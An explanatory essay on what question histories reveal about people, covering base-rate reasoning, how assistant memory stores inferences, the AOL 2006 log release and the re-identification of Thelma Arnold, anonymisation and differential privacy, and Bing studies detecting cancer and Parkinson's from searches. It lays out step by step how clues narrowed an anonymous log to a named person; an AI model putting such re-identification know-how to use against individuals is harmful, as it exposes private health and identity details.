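# What a Person's Questions Reveal, and What an AI Assistant with Memory Should Infer from Them

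## How a series of questions becomes evidence about the person asking

Search engines and AI assistants store the questions people ask, usually with the time and an account number or other identifier. One person's questions, in order, form a question history, which can point to things the person never wrote down, such as an illness, a religion or a state of mind. Medical researchers have searched these histories for early signs of disease, and companies have mined similar records to sell things. The subject matters more in practice now that assistants such as ChatGPT carry information about a user from one conversation into later ones, a feature their makers call memory.

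Take an invented example. Over seven weeks, one person asks an assistant:

- Why has coffee started to make me feel sick?
- Which soft cheeses use unpasteurised milk?
- What can I take for a headache instead of ibuprofen?
- Can I get a refund on a scuba-diving course?
- How much folic acid does an ordinary multivitamin contain?
- How much leave does a company owe someone who joined ten months ago?

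Anyone might ask any one of these questions. Together they suggest early pregnancy, because they cover nausea, a food and a drug that doctors advise against during pregnancy, a sport to give up, a supplement, and time off work. But the person may be asking for a pregnant friend, researching a character in a novel, or working in a pharmacy. Two or three people may share the account. She may also be trying to conceive, or may have miscarried in week five, in which case a cheerful guess that she is pregnant would be wrong and cruel.

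Such explanations are common enough to matter. Costa-Gomes, Tolmachev and colleagues (2026), in *How people use Copilot for Health*, sorted over 500,000 health conversations with Microsoft's assistant Copilot. One in seven of those about symptoms or conditions concerned someone other than the user, such as a child, a parent or a partner. Academic work and medical paperwork were among the most common purposes on desktop computers, so someone who asks several questions about a disease may just be studying for an exam. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026), in *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?*, studied 15,555 health conversations from people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan who had donated their ChatGPT histories. Between 46% and 64% of the conversations, depending on the country, were about the user's own health. That share is lower than in the Copilot study, but it covers every kind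 of health conversation, including general questions that may not be about any particular patient. Both studies used a language model to classify whose health each conversation was about, based only on the conversation, so a user who writes "I" on her sister's behalf would probably be counted as asking for herself.

The questions also have to stay linked to one another. *Automatic Taxonomy Extraction from Query Logs with no Additional Sources of Information* (2015) describes two search logs from 2006. AOL gave each user one permanent identifier, so three months of a person's searches could be linked. Microsoft's MSN search changed its identifiers every 30 minutes, so a question about cheese could not be linked to the same person's searches on other days. An assistant account resembles the AOL log but covers a longer period. The histories that Roy Chowdhury and Garimella collected span more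 than three years.

### Disclosure, inference and names

Someone who types "I am 30 weeks pregnant" discloses a pregnancy, but the six questions contain no such statement, so concluding from them that their author is pregnant is an inference. *Exploring Time-Dependent Concerns about Pregnancy and Childbirth from Search Logs* (Fourney, White and Horvitz, 2015) shows how disclosures from many people can support such inferences. From 18 months of queries to Microsoft's search engine Bing, the researchers selected the 13,030 people who had typed "I am N weeks pregnant", with N between 4 and 42, excluding hedged versions such as "I think I am". Because each statement dates the pregnancy, they could match the person's other searches to weeks of pregnancy and see which phrases were typical of each week. Searches for the glucose tolerance test, for instance, cluster around weeks 24 to 28, when clinics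 usually run it.

Then they applied the calendar to people who had not said they were pregnant. In their example, a fictitious searcher, Alice, looks up a positive pregnancy test on 2 April, the glucose tolerance test on 20 September and "2 cm dilated" on 28 November. Each query gives a rough estimate of how far along she is, such as week 4 for the first and week 28 for the second. The line that best fits these estimates has a slope of 1.017, so Alice advances about one week of pregnancy per calendar week, as expected in a real pregnancy. The working version used 300 three-word phrases and accepted slopes between 0.85 and 1.15. Because newly pregnant searchers often read ahead, they fitted the line with a method that still works when up to about 30% of the data are bad. They classified 93,463 people as having been through a pregnancy, about seven times as many as had said they were pregnant.

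Two of the researchers then read the histories of 100 people whom the method had flagged and who had disclosed nothing. Both judged that 99 had experienced a pregnancy. The other had been asking about a pregnant Rottweiler. But the raters, like the classifier, had only the queries to work from, and nobody could contact the searchers. A father-to-be who looks up each test when it is due would pass the slope test and quite possibly convince the raters too. The study also compared the estimated timing of births among 1,892 searchers with official birth statistics. It matched the national pattern very closely (a correlation of 0.97), but it would match just as closely if some of those searchers were partners. So the method is good at detecting a pregnancy in a searcher's life, but whether the searcher is the one who is pregnant remains partly a guess.

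The Bing log identified users by number, and the method did not need their names. Attribute inference means working out a trait such as pregnancy, age or religion from what people write or do. Re-identification means linking a nameless record to a named person. Costa-Gomes and colleagues list the two separately among the things they did not attempt with the Copilot data, and they are right to do so because either can happen without the other. An analyst can be fairly sure that user 4417 is pregnant without knowing who that is. But an assistant's user has often signed in with an email address, in which case no re-identification is needed and whatever the software infers is attached to a known customer.

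### Base rates

How much a series of questions proves depends partly on how common the suspected condition is. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, makes this plain when written with odds:

$$\frac{P(H \mid E)}{P(\lnot H \mid E)} = \frac{P(H)}{P(\lnot H)} \times \frac{P(E \mid H)}{P(E \mid \lnot H)}$$

*H* is the hypothesis that the person has the condition, and *E* is the evidence, the series of questions. The left side is the odds on *H* after seeing the questions. The odds before seeing them, P(*H*)/P(¬*H*), come from the base rate, the share of the population with the condition. The final fraction is the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more likely someone with the condition is to ask this series of questions than someone without it.

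Suppose 1 person in 10,000 has some illness, and people who have it are 500 times as likely to ask a certain series of questions as people who don't. The odds that a person has the illness start at 1 to 9,999. If they ask those questions, multiplying by 500 gives odds of 500 to 9,999, which is a probability of 500/10,499, or about 4.8%.

Counting people may make this less surprising. In a city of a million, 100 people have the illness. If half of them ask the series of questions, that is 50 people. If one in a thousand of the other 999,900 also asks it, that is about 1,000 more. Software that flags everyone who asks will therefore flag about 1,050 people, of whom about 1,000 are false positives, meaning they don't have the illness. Anyone it flags is therefore probably healthy in this respect, even though asking the series is strong evidence of the illness.

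The same evidence leads to a much higher probability when the condition is common. If 1 user in 100 is pregnant, a likelihood ratio of 500 raises the probability of pregnancy to about 83%. Pregnancy is easier to infer than a rare cancer because it is more common and follows a timetable, so success in inferring pregnancy is little evidence that rare cancers can be inferred too.

Finding the likelihood ratio is harder than using it. It is tempting to build it up one question at a time. Suppose that each of six questions is 10 times likelier from people with the rare illness. Multiply the six tens together and the ratio is a million, enough to turn 1 in 10,000 into 99%. But the multiplication is valid only if the questions are independent within each group. Among people who have the illness, asking one must make the others no likelier, and the same must hold among people who do not have it.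 Real questions come in clumps. Someone who reads an article about foods to avoid in pregnancy will look up cheese, then sushi, then liver, whatever the reason for reading it. For two questions the correct formula is

$$\frac{P(E_1, E_2 \mid H)}{P(E_1, E_2 \mid \lnot H)} = \frac{P(E_1 \mid H)}{P(E_1 \mid \lnot H)} \times \frac{P(E_2 \mid E_1, H)}{P(E_2 \mid E_1, \lnot H)}$$

A host who has already asked about cheese for a pregnant guest is nearly as likely to ask about sushi as the guest is, so the last fraction is close to 1 and the sushi question adds almost no evidence. In the extreme case, all six questions have a single cause. The six factors of ten then count as only one, and the probability of the rare illness is 0.1%, not the 99% given by the naive sum.

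The rival explanations also limit how strong the evidence can be. Suppose that 1 in 500 people without a condition has some reason, such as a sick sister, to ask exactly what a patient would ask. Someone without the condition is then at least 1/500 as likely to produce the series as someone with it, so the likelihood ratio cannot exceed 500, however many questions the history contains. For an illness that 1 in 10,000 people have, that keeps the probability at or below 4.8%. Further questions help only if a person asking on a sister's behalf would not ask them. Timing can rule out some rival explanations. The slope test of Fourney and colleagues would reject the history of a novelist who covers nine months of pregnancy in an afternoon, though it would accept that of a husband who asks questions as his wife's pregnancy progresses.

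### How an assistant remembers

A conversation does not in itself change a language model. What users experience as memory is stored text that other software adds to the model's input along with the new message. *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Chat* (Loomba and Leong, 2026) therefore describes an AI system that remembers its user as one designed to read selected notes.

Some of the notes are saved entries, each a short statement about the user. ChatGPT has had these since April 2024. According to OpenAI's *Dreaming*, they depended on strong cues, such as an instruction to remember a trip to Singapore in July. Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context* explains that Claude, the company's assistant, saves topics during a conversation, unprompted or on request.

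A background summary is an overview of many past chats that software writes, without a cue from the user, for the assistant to use in later conversations. OpenAI added this feature to ChatGPT in April 2025 and rebuilt it in 2026. An older version of Claude's memory, still in use on some business accounts, updates its summary every 24 hours. ChatGPT users can view a memory summary on a page, but OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* says the summary may not include everything the assistant can draw on.

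Retrieval instead leaves the old chats as they are and searches them when that seems useful for answering a new message. Claude adds passages from earlier conversations to the model's input, and the user sees on screen that it has run a search. ChatGPT can also refer back to past chats when they seem likely to improve an answer.

A written note is much easier to search and reuse than the chats behind it. None of the six questions contains the word "pregnant", so a person who got into the account and searched for that word would find nothing. They would have to read through weeks of recipes and spreadsheets to notice the pattern. A search by meaning might do better, but it would still return fragments for someone to piece together. A note reading "pregnant, due in spring" is one line long, so it fits into the input of every later conversation, and a program can sort or copy it without repeating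 the reasoning.

A one-line note also leaves out the reasoning behind it. An 83% guess looks the same as a fact, and the note no longer mentions that the person might have been asking for a friend or researching a novel. In *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it*, Anthropic advertises that its memory files are short and that correcting one corrects every later conversation. An error in one of those files also carries into every later conversation. A note can outlast its evidence, because deleting a chat does not automatically delete the entries that Anthropic or OpenAI has saved from it. By default, Claude does not store information about health, religion and similar topics, but users can choose to let it.

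### Five things an assistant can do with an inference

An assistant, or the company behind it, can draw an inference, use it, state it, keep it or pass it on. These are separate acts, and a rule can permit one while forbidding another.

Inferring something about a person means reaching a conclusion, whether or not anyone acts on it. Working offline, Fourney and colleagues drew 93,463 inferences about people who had used a search engine, without changing the search results those people saw.

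Using an inference means letting it change what the person gets. *How Companies Learn Your Secrets* (Duhigg, 2012) reported that the American retailer Target estimated how likely shoppers were to be pregnant from their purchases of about 25 products, after learning the pattern from women who had joined its baby registry. Some women reacted badly to the resulting advertisements, so Target kept using the inference but hid it by placing advertisements for lawnmowers next to those for nappies, which made the selection look random. Target told Duhigg that nearly all of his statements contained inaccuracies but declined to identify any.

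Using what an assistant has stored about people can also protect them. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella had a language model grade ChatGPT's health answers twice, the second time with a profile of what each user had revealed in earlier chats. About one in four conversations rated safe without the profile were rated unsafe for that user with it. The grader was not a clinician. The profiles also contained only what users had revealed, so the result is better evidence for using disclosures than for using guesses. Still, it means that an assistant that ignores everything it has stored about a person will sometimes give that person bad advice.

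Stating an inference means putting it into words that the person, or anyone looking over her shoulder, can read. Fourney and colleagues imagined a flight search that shows an expectant mother each airline's policy on flying while pregnant. This would be helpful, but it would also reveal on the screen that the search engine had inferred her pregnancy.

ChatGPT's memory page has an option called "Don't mention this again". OpenAI explains that selecting it makes ChatGPT refer to the information less often but does not delete the original source.

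An assistant can also pass an inference on to somebody else in the course of using it. With memory switched on, ChatGPT may include remembered details, such as a location or a diet, in its web search queries. If it remembered a pregnancy, a query about restaurants could reveal it to the search provider. Duhigg also tells of a father near Minneapolis who complained to a Target store about the baby coupons his teenage daughter was receiving, and later apologised because she was pregnant. The story rests on one employee's word, but if it is true, the coupons revealed the pregnancy to her father before she had told him.

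Whether such an act is wrong depends on more than how secret the fact is. Contextual integrity, an account of privacy by the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum, holds that information should flow according to the norms of the setting it came from. *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?* (Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues, 2026) explains that, under this account, what is appropriate depends on factors such as the type of information, the social context, the recipient and the principle that governs the transfer. A woman who tells her midwife that she is pregnant expects the midwife to tell the obstetrician, but the midwife would break the clinic's norms by telling the woman's employer the same fact. Inferences are hard to fit into this account because the woman who asked the six questions never stated the conclusion, so she had no chance to attach conditions to it. One could apply the norms of the conversation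 in which she asked the questions to the conclusion drawn from them. The assistant could then warn her about ibuprofen but could not share the conclusion with an advertiser. But those norms are still unsettled, because people have been talking to assistants for only a few years and many use a single account for work, health and cooking.

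## How AOL's 2006 search logs led to a named person

At the end of July 2006, the American internet company AOL put 21,011,340 search queries on a public website. They came from 657,426 accounts and covered March to May that year. The World Privacy Forum described the files in a complaint to the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer-protection regulator (*FTC Complaint About Search AOL Data Releases*, 2006). AOL had grouped the queries by account and replaced each user name with a number. Each line gave that number, the words typed, the time to the second and, if the person clicked on a result, its rank and the website's domain.

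AOL meant the data for research. In its notes, it suggested studying personalisation, which means fitting search results to a person's past searches. That required giving all of a person's searches the same number, which also made the person easier to identify. AOL took the files down about a week later, but others had already copied them, and by 9 August anyone could search the copies by keyword or user number.

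### From user 4417749 to Thelma Arnold

On the same day, *A Face Is Exposed for AOL Searcher No. 4417749* (Barbaro and Zeller, 2006) in the New York Times named the person behind one of the numbers. User 4417749 had searched for "landscapers in Lilburn, Ga", several people with the surname Arnold, and homes sold in Shadow Lake, a subdivision in Gwinnett County, which includes Lilburn.

Lilburn had just over 11,000 residents, and an online phone directory listed only 14 Arnolds there, according to *User 4XXXXX9*, a study by the computer scientist Adar on how to make such logs safer. Reporters could call that many people, and they reached Thelma Arnold, a 62-year-old widow. When they read part of the search list to her, she said, "Those are my searches."

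One can measure this kind of narrowing in bits. A bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question that halves the number of candidates. For *N* candidates and a clue that fits a fraction *p* of them,

$$\text{bits needed to single out one person} = \log_2 N, \qquad \text{bits the clue supplies} = \log_2 \frac{1}{p}$$

The United States had about 300 million people in 2006, so singling out one of them took about 28 bits.

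| What is known about the searcher | People left | Bits still needed |
|---|---|---|
| Lives in the United States | about 300 million | 28.2 |
| Lives in Gwinnett County | 588,000 | 19.2 |
| Lives in Lilburn | about 11,000 | 13.4 |
| Is one of the Arnolds in the phone directory | 14 | 3.8 |
| Confirms on the phone that the searches are hers | 1 | 0 |

The surname supplied the most information, 9.6 bits, but it was also the least reliable clue, because people often look up surnames other than their own. If she had been looking for an old schoolfriend called Arnold, all 14 phone numbers the reporters had would have belonged to the wrong people. The phone call supplied the last 3.8 bits and was also the only real test of the guess.

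Two clues together can reveal less or more than the sum of their separate bits. A county adds nothing once the town is known. Adar gives an example of clues that reveal more together. About 600,000 Americans live in a place called Springfield, and nearly 6 million people live in Louisiana. If the two facts were unrelated, about 12,000 people would fit both, but Springfield, Louisiana, has only 395 residents. Someone who types "Springfield" and "Louisiana" in separate searches may therefore have revealed more than someone who names Lilburn.

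People who already know something about a searcher need less information from the log to identify them. The World Privacy Forum imagined a teacher who had told a pupil to look up a particular subject. The teacher could find that search, note the user number and read everything else the pupil had typed. A website could also identify a visitor by matching the times in AOL's files to its own record of visits, and if the visitor had registered there, it would have a name.

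### The right woman, perhaps the wrong illnesses

Arnold's searches included "hand tremors", "dry mouth", "bipolar" and "nicotine effects on the body". A stranger might conclude from these that she smoked and had several illnesses. She told Barbaro and Zeller that she routinely looked up medical conditions for her friends to ease their worries, and that the nicotine search was for a friend who needed to quit smoking. Her explanation is plausible, though anyone whose searches were about to appear in a newspaper would have a reason to give it.

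The reporters identified the right woman, but they could easily have drawn the wrong conclusion about her health from the same log. A false belief about user 4417749's health does little harm until somebody attaches it to Thelma Arnold.

The case of User 927 shows how much damage a search log can do without proving anything. The Consumerist, a consumer-affairs blog, drew attention to this account, whose searches ranged from flowers and pop lyrics to bestiality and child sexual abuse. The account became notorious and inspired a play. But the log records only what somebody typed while using the account, not why they typed it. Several people may have shared the account, as the World Privacy Forum pointed out about AOL accounts in general.

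If somebody had traced user 927 to a named householder by the method that led to Arnold, the searches that pointed to the address might have come from one member of the household looking for a plumber, and the disturbing searches from a lodger or a teenager. In that case the identification would still have looked convincing, and the neighbours would probably have blamed the wrong person.

Within hours, a reader commenting on the security expert Bruce Schneier's blog post *AOL Releases Massive Amount of Search Data* (2006) asked how to tell a person who searches for "how to kill your wife" and means it from an aspiring mystery writer. Another reader replied that software could at best rank people by suspicion. Without some known criminals in the log, nobody could tell how far down the ranking to look. This is even harder because very few people ever murder a spouse, while many watch crime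 dramas.

### What it cost AOL

AOL apologised, and its spokesman called the release a "screw up". Its chief technology officer, Maureen Govern, left two weeks later. In *Privacy breach spurs AOL shake-up*, Jesdanun (2006) reported for the Associated Press that the company also dismissed the researcher who had released the data and that researcher's supervisor. Jesdanun's source would not say whether Govern had left voluntarily. The chief executive, Jonathan Miller, told employees that those responsible had not taken their proposal to AOL's privacy team.

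Arnold said she would cancel her subscription. According to UPI's *AOL snafu disrupts Georgia woman's life* (2006), she compared the release to somebody opening her mailbox, reading her mail and putting it back, but she had no interest in suing.

Two privacy groups filed complaints with the Federal Trade Commission within two weeks of the release becoming news. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), which campaigns for civil liberties online, filed first and the World Privacy Forum two days later, according to Computerworld's *Privacy group files FTC complaint against AOL* (2006). Both argued that AOL had deceived its customers, because its privacy policy never mentioned giving their searches to the public. EFF's *Request for Investigation and Complaint for Injunctive Relief* (2006) also reported that the files included 175 searches that appeared to contain Social Security numbers, 8,457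 with apparent phone numbers and 10,835 with apparent street addresses. The World Privacy Forum wanted AOL to notify everyone affected, compensate them and submit to audits for at least 20 years.

Nobody knows how many people strangers identified from the logs. The World Privacy Forum cited a Washington Post report that EFF had named 10 to 15 people in a confidential annex. *Privacy Preserving Web Query Log Publishing* (Milani Fard, 2012), a survey of the field, reports that the incident made other companies reluctant to give researchers any logs at all.

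### Attempts to make a log safe to publish

AOL had removed only the user names, but removing names and numbers from the queries too would still have left clues to who wrote them. In *I know what you did last summer* (2007), Jones, Kumar and colleagues trained simple classifiers, programs that sort examples into categories, to guess a searcher's gender, age and location from a series of queries. Together the guesses reduced the set of possible users to between 1/300 and 1/600 of what chance would give, a gain of 8 or 9 bits. Among AOL's 657,426 accounts, that would leave between 1,100 and 2,200, from which an acquaintance might well be able to pick out the searcher. The method stayed surprisingly accurate after the researchers had removed names and other identifying details. This is worrying because an American court has since ordered OpenAI to hand over 20 million ChatGPT logs without names.

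Another idea was to replace every word with a code, which a reader of Schneier's blog had proposed on the day of his post. If "landscapers" always becomes the same code, researchers can still study patterns without reading the queries. Kumar, Novak and colleagues showed in *On Anonymizing Query Logs via Token-based Hashing* that statistics can partly undo this. The codes for common words appear often, so an attacker with another search log can match codes to words by frequency.

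Adar tried deleting rare queries, which often identify the searcher. In AOL's files, 90% of distinct queries occurred only once. Deleting them left 46% of the log and removed every Social Security and credit card number. It also cut Arnold's queries from 224 to 84, removing her searches for other Arnolds and for her home town. The best remaining clue was her search for the Gwinnett Humane Society, which serves the county's 588,000 people, and that disappeared too when Adar deleted queries that occurred twice.

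Common queries such as "Springfield" and "Louisiana" can identify someone in combination even after rare ones are deleted, so Adar also considered giving each person a new number every day. But people repeat their searches, which can link their numbers. When Adar took one day's searches and looked for the 100 most similar sets in the collection, about six on average came from the same person. Splitting each history by interest, so that a person's football and cooking searches appeared to come from two people, cut this to about two. It divided Arnold's history among 165 apparent people. The software correctly grouped two of her searches about New Zealand but assigned "retirement in australia" to a different apparent person.

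This protection also makes the logs much less useful to researchers. Splitting by interest would probably assign the searches about soft cheese, ibuprofen and a scuba refund in the pregnancy example to three different users, which would hide the pattern from researchers as well as snoops. Removing the ID numbers altogether and bundling several people's searches together doesn't solve the problem either. Jones, Kumar and colleagues (2008) found that unusual users still stand out within a bundle and that an attacker can separate its queries into threads belonging to individuals.

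Korolova, Kenthapadi and colleagues, in *Releasing Search Queries and Clicks Privately* (2009), gave up on publishing histories. They published a list of popular queries with approximate counts of how often people had made each search and clicked on each result. Their method satisfies a version of differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much one person's data can affect what a company publishes. Let *D*₁ and *D*₂ be two logs that differ only in one person's searches. A randomised publishing method *A* is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set *S* of possible publications,

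$$\Pr[A(D_1) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon} \Pr[A(D_2) \in S] + \delta$$

Apart from the small allowance δ, adding Arnold's searches to the log can make any publication at most $e^{\varepsilon}$ times as likely. The likelihood ratio in Bayes' rule is therefore at most $e^{\varepsilon}$. Korolova and colleagues often set $e^{\varepsilon}$ at 10 and δ at 1 in 100,000. Suppose somebody thought there was a 0.01% chance that Arnold had made a certain search. Ignoring δ, the publication could raise that probability to at most about 0.1%, whatever else that person knew.

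The software keeps only the first *d* queries from each person, so that no one person can affect the counts much. It counts how often each remaining query occurs, adds a random number to the count and publishes the query only if the total exceeds a threshold. It also adds a new random number to each count it publishes. With 20 queries per person and the settings above, the threshold is 140. A query that occurs more than 170 times is almost certain to appear, and one that occurs fewer than 110 times is almost certain not to.

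The randomness is necessary because an exact cut-off would leak information. If the software published every query with a count above 140, an attacker who knew that other people had made a query 140 times would learn from its publication that the target had made it too. The allowance δ is also necessary. If only Arnold typed a certain query, the method has a small chance of publishing it from a log that includes her and no chance from a log that doesn't, and no finite ratio can cover that difference. Goetz, Machanavajjhala and colleagues found in *Privacy in Search Logs* (2009) that the strict version, with δ at zero, cannot produce useful results.

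Korolova and colleagues tested the procedure on a week of searches from a major search engine. It released at most about 0.75% of the distinct queries, but because popular queries recur often, these made up between 10% and 35% of all searches, depending on *d*. In a year's data, the nine most common searches beginning "fear of" were the same before and after the procedure, though in a slightly different order, so a social scientist studying phobias would have lost little. The procedure released "how to tie a windsor knot" but almost certainly would not have released a search for landscapers in Lilburn.

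An attacker could abuse the system by opening about 180 accounts and searching for a stranger's credit card number from each, which would push the number over the threshold. The attacker would have to know the number already, so the attack could expose the stranger but wouldn't tell the attacker anything new.

The larger drawback is that the published list contains no individual histories. It might show that thousands of people had asked about soft cheese and thousands about ibuprofen, but not whether any of them were the same people. Nobody could run the pregnancy slope test of Fourney and colleagues on it. The method also doesn't limit what a search company does with the original log. AOL could have published only noisy counts in 2006 and still kept Arnold's searches, in order, on its own computers.

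## Signs of cancer and Parkinson's disease in Bing searches

Pancreatic cancer is hard to catch early because its first symptoms, such as back pain, indigestion and itchy skin, usually have a more common cause. By the time a patient's eyes turn yellow, the tumour is often too advanced to remove. Paparrizos, White and Horvitz (2016), in *Screening for Pancreatic Adenocarcinoma Using Signals From Web Search Logs*, asked whether people's searches could reveal the disease months earlier. They used a Bing log that, like AOL's files, linked each person's searches over time, but it covered up to 18 months and stayed inside Microsoft.

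The log contained no medical records, so the researchers looked for searches that a new patient might make, such as "I was told I have pancreatic cancer, what to expect". They first removed people whose searches were more than 20% health-related, since they were probably health professionals. Of the remaining 7.4 million people, 479,787 had searched for pancreatic cancer and 3,203 had written as if they had just been diagnosed with it. The positive cases were the 1,072 of those 3,203 who had earlier looked up at least one symptom. The negative cases were the 3,025,046 people who had looked up symptoms but never pancreatic cancer.

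The researchers discarded each positive case's searches from the last week before the announcement, because the person might already have heard the news. They turned the earlier searches into measurements, called features, that a classifier could use. Some features recorded which of 21 kinds of symptom the person had looked up, in what order, and whether these searches were increasing. Others covered risk factors such as smoking, the topics of other searches, and the person's age and gender, which separate Bing software had inferred. The classifier combined many small decision trees, and the researchers tested it only on people whose data they had not used to train it.

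The most informative feature was the number of different symptoms a person had looked up. A search for back pain alone was slight evidence against cancer, because so many people without the disease search for it, but a search for back pain followed by one for yellow skin or eyes was evidence of cancer.

### How many flagged people would be ill

The classifier gave each person a score, and the researchers had to choose the score that would trigger a flag. *Detecting Devastating Diseases in Search Logs*, the companion paper by Paparrizos, White and Horvitz, gives fuller results. At the strictest setting, which flagged 1 in 100,000 of the negative cases, the classifier caught 52 of the 1,072 positive cases, or 4.9%, and raised about 30 false alarms. Allowing ten times as many false alarms raised the share caught, known as recall, to 8.3%.

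To test how early the signal appeared, the researchers took 337 positive cases with long search histories and hid more and more of their recent searches. The strictest setting caught 24 cases with one week hidden and 22 with 21 weeks hidden.

Going by the 52 and the 30, a flagged person is more likely ill than not. But 35 in every 100,000 people in that data were positive cases, and the disease is rarer than that in the general population. *Identification of patients at risk for pancreatic cancer in a 3-year timeframe* (2025) puts its incidence at 13.2 per 100,000. Suppose Bing ran the classifier once on 10 million people, of whom 1,320 had the disease or would soon be diagnosed with it. Bayes' rule and the published rates then give these results:

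| Share of healthy people flagged | Recall | Ill people flagged | Healthy people flagged | Chance that a flagged person is ill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 4.9% | 64 | 100 | 39% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 8.3% | 110 | 1,000 | 10% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 17.3% | 228 | 10,000 | 2.2% |
| 1 in 100 | 36.5% | 481 | 100,000 | 0.5% |
| 1 in 10 | 72.0% | 951 | 1,000,000 | 0.1% |

The real chances could be higher, because people who search for these symptoms are probably more likely than average to have the disease. They could also be lower, because a search engine would presumably check everyone repeatedly, and each check of a healthy person could set off a false alarm.

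Recall is also lower than it looks, because the classifier can't flag anyone who never looks up a symptom. Of the 3,203 people who wrote as if newly diagnosed, two-thirds had never looked one up. The classifier caught 52, or 1.6% of the 3,203.

### Whose diagnosis was it?

All these figures depend on treating a typed sentence as a diagnosis. The researchers accepted the phrase "just diagnosed with pancreatic cancer", for example, but it doesn't show who has the cancer. A man might type it after his father is diagnosed.

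Paparrizos and colleagues acknowledge that they had no confirmed diagnoses, but they found that over 40% of the positive cases searched for treatments in the weeks after the announcement, often by technical names such as the Whipple procedure, an operation on the pancreas. Only 0.5% of the negative cases ever did. This is good evidence that somebody had the cancer, but that person may not have been the searcher, as with the pregnancies that Fourney and colleagues detected.

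Relatives may do a large share of this searching. *The Role of Web-Based Health Information in Help-Seeking Behavior* (2017) reports on 113 people with lung cancer. In 23 cases, somebody had looked up the symptoms online before the diagnosis. A relative or friend had done at least some of the searching in 20 of those cases, and the patient had in seven.

This also makes the false-positive rate look lower than it is. A daughter who looks up her father's jaundice and later types "just diagnosed with pancreatic cancer" becomes a positive case, so flagging her counts as a success. If the classifier also flagged one such relative for every patient in the first row of the table, 64 of the 228 flagged people would be ill, or 28% instead of 39%.

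White and Horvitz (2016) applied the same method to lung cancer in *Evaluation of the Feasibility of Screening Patients for Early Signs*. They again used the searches themselves to infer who had been diagnosed, so the study does not test whether that inference is accurate.

### Searches matched to hospital diagnoses

In *Using online search activity for earlier detection of gynaecological malignancy*, Barcroft, Yom-Tov and colleagues (2024) started from hospital diagnoses instead. They recruited women referred to a London hospital with suspected gynaecological cancer, most of them by a family doctor, and asked them to download their Google search histories. They approached 844 women and included 235 in the analysis, of whom 61 had cancer, mostly ovarian. They used searches from the two years before the referral, ending the day before it so that the consultation could not influence the searches.

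They measured accuracy by the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that the classifier gives a higher score to a randomly chosen person with the disease than to a randomly chosen person without it. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect classifier gives 1. The Bing classifier for pancreatic cancer had an AUC of 0.90. In London, searches made up to a year before referral gave 0.64, and searches up to 60 days before gave 0.74. About a third of the women had never looked up a medical condition on Google. Leaving them out, and adjusting upwards for the smaller sample, raised the AUC to 0.82.

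The signal was still there, but weaker. The Bing classifier had detected 36% of its positive cases while wrongly flagging only 1% of the others. One version of the model detected the same share of cancers but wrongly flagged 8% of the women without cancer. In the London clinic, where 26% of the women had cancer, a flag from this model would raise the probability of cancer to about 61%. For a cancer that 1 woman in 1,000 has, the same flag would raise it to less than 0.5%.

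The London test was harder, though, because the women without cancer also had worrying symptoms, whereas the Bing study compared its positive cases with anyone who had looked up a symptom. Barcroft and colleagues think comparisons with healthy people made earlier results too optimistic. The two studies also covered different cancers, and the London study included only 174 women without cancer, too few to measure the false-positive rate of 1 in 100,000 that the case for screening Bing users depends on.

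The women in the London study also filled in a questionnaire about their symptoms. Surprisingly, adding their answers to the model lowered its adjusted score from 0.82 to 0.77. The symptoms they reported also didn't match the ones they had searched for. Barcroft and colleagues suggest that searches capture other things that matter, such as diet. The model may also have picked up some coincidences, because it had thousands of possible words to use and only 61 cancers to learn from.

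### A tremor in the mouse cursor

Bing also recorded how people moved the mouse on its results pages. In *Detecting neurodegenerative disorders from web search signals*, White, Doraiswamy and Horvitz (2018) used these recordings to look for Parkinson's disease, which causes tremor and can impair thinking. They measured the cursor's speed and changes of direction, and counted its small back-and-forth movements, up to 20 pixels each way. They also noted how often people repeated a search or clicked the same result again.

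As before, the positive cases were people who had written as if newly diagnosed, but this time the researchers excluded anyone whose searches suggested that the patient was someone else, such as a parent or spouse. That left 703 people, compared with 31.3 million who had only looked up symptoms. The four most informative features were the time between repeated searches, the share of searches that were repeats, the number of cursor tremors and the frequency of those tremors. All four ranked above the share of searches that mentioned a symptom.

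The classifier identified 34.6% of the positive cases and flagged 0.1% of the negative ones, or about 243 people correctly flagged and 31,300 false alarms. But the method of finding patients probably missed most of them, so some of the false alarms may have been patients who never typed anything about a diagnosis. Positive cases made up 1 in 45,000 of the people studied, whereas White and colleagues put the number of people with Parkinson's worldwide at 7 to 10 million, or roughly 1 in 1,000. At that rate, about a quarter of the people flagged would have the disease.

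A smaller comparison is better evidence that cursor movements helped the classifier identify Parkinson's. Among people who had searched for tremors, the researchers compared 309 who wrote that they had Parkinson's with 307 who wrote that they had essential tremor, a different disorder that doctors can confuse with early Parkinson's. Since both groups had searched for tremors, the classifier could not distinguish them by that topic alone. Its AUC was 0.92, and removing the cursor movement data lowered it by 23%, more than removing any other type of data.

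These labels also came from searches, but other researchers have studied mouse movements in people known to have such conditions. Gajos, Reinecke and colleagues (2019) gave a short mouse test to 46 people with parkinsonism (the group of movement problems typical of Parkinson's), 95 with ataxia (poor coordination) and 29 others. They concluded in *Computer mouse use captures ataxia and parkinsonism, enabling accurate measurement and detection* that mouse use can reveal both conditions. This makes the Bing finding more plausible, but it doesn't confirm that Bing's logs can be used to identify patients, because the participants were taking a test designed for the purpose.

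White and colleagues averaged the cursor measurements over all of a person's searches, including those unrelated to health, such as a search for football scores. Avoiding the words "hands shaking" therefore might not keep a tremor private. A chat history could also show signs of memory trouble, even if an assistant recorded only text, because it would show that a person had asked the same question three times in a week, which she may not know herself.

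### Why healthy people search like patients

Looking up more and more symptoms was one of the signs of pancreatic cancer, but worry can produce the same pattern in a healthy person. In *Cyberchondria* (2009), White and Horvitz studied how searches about common symptoms turn into searches about serious illnesses, and attributed this to the way people use search engines to diagnose themselves.

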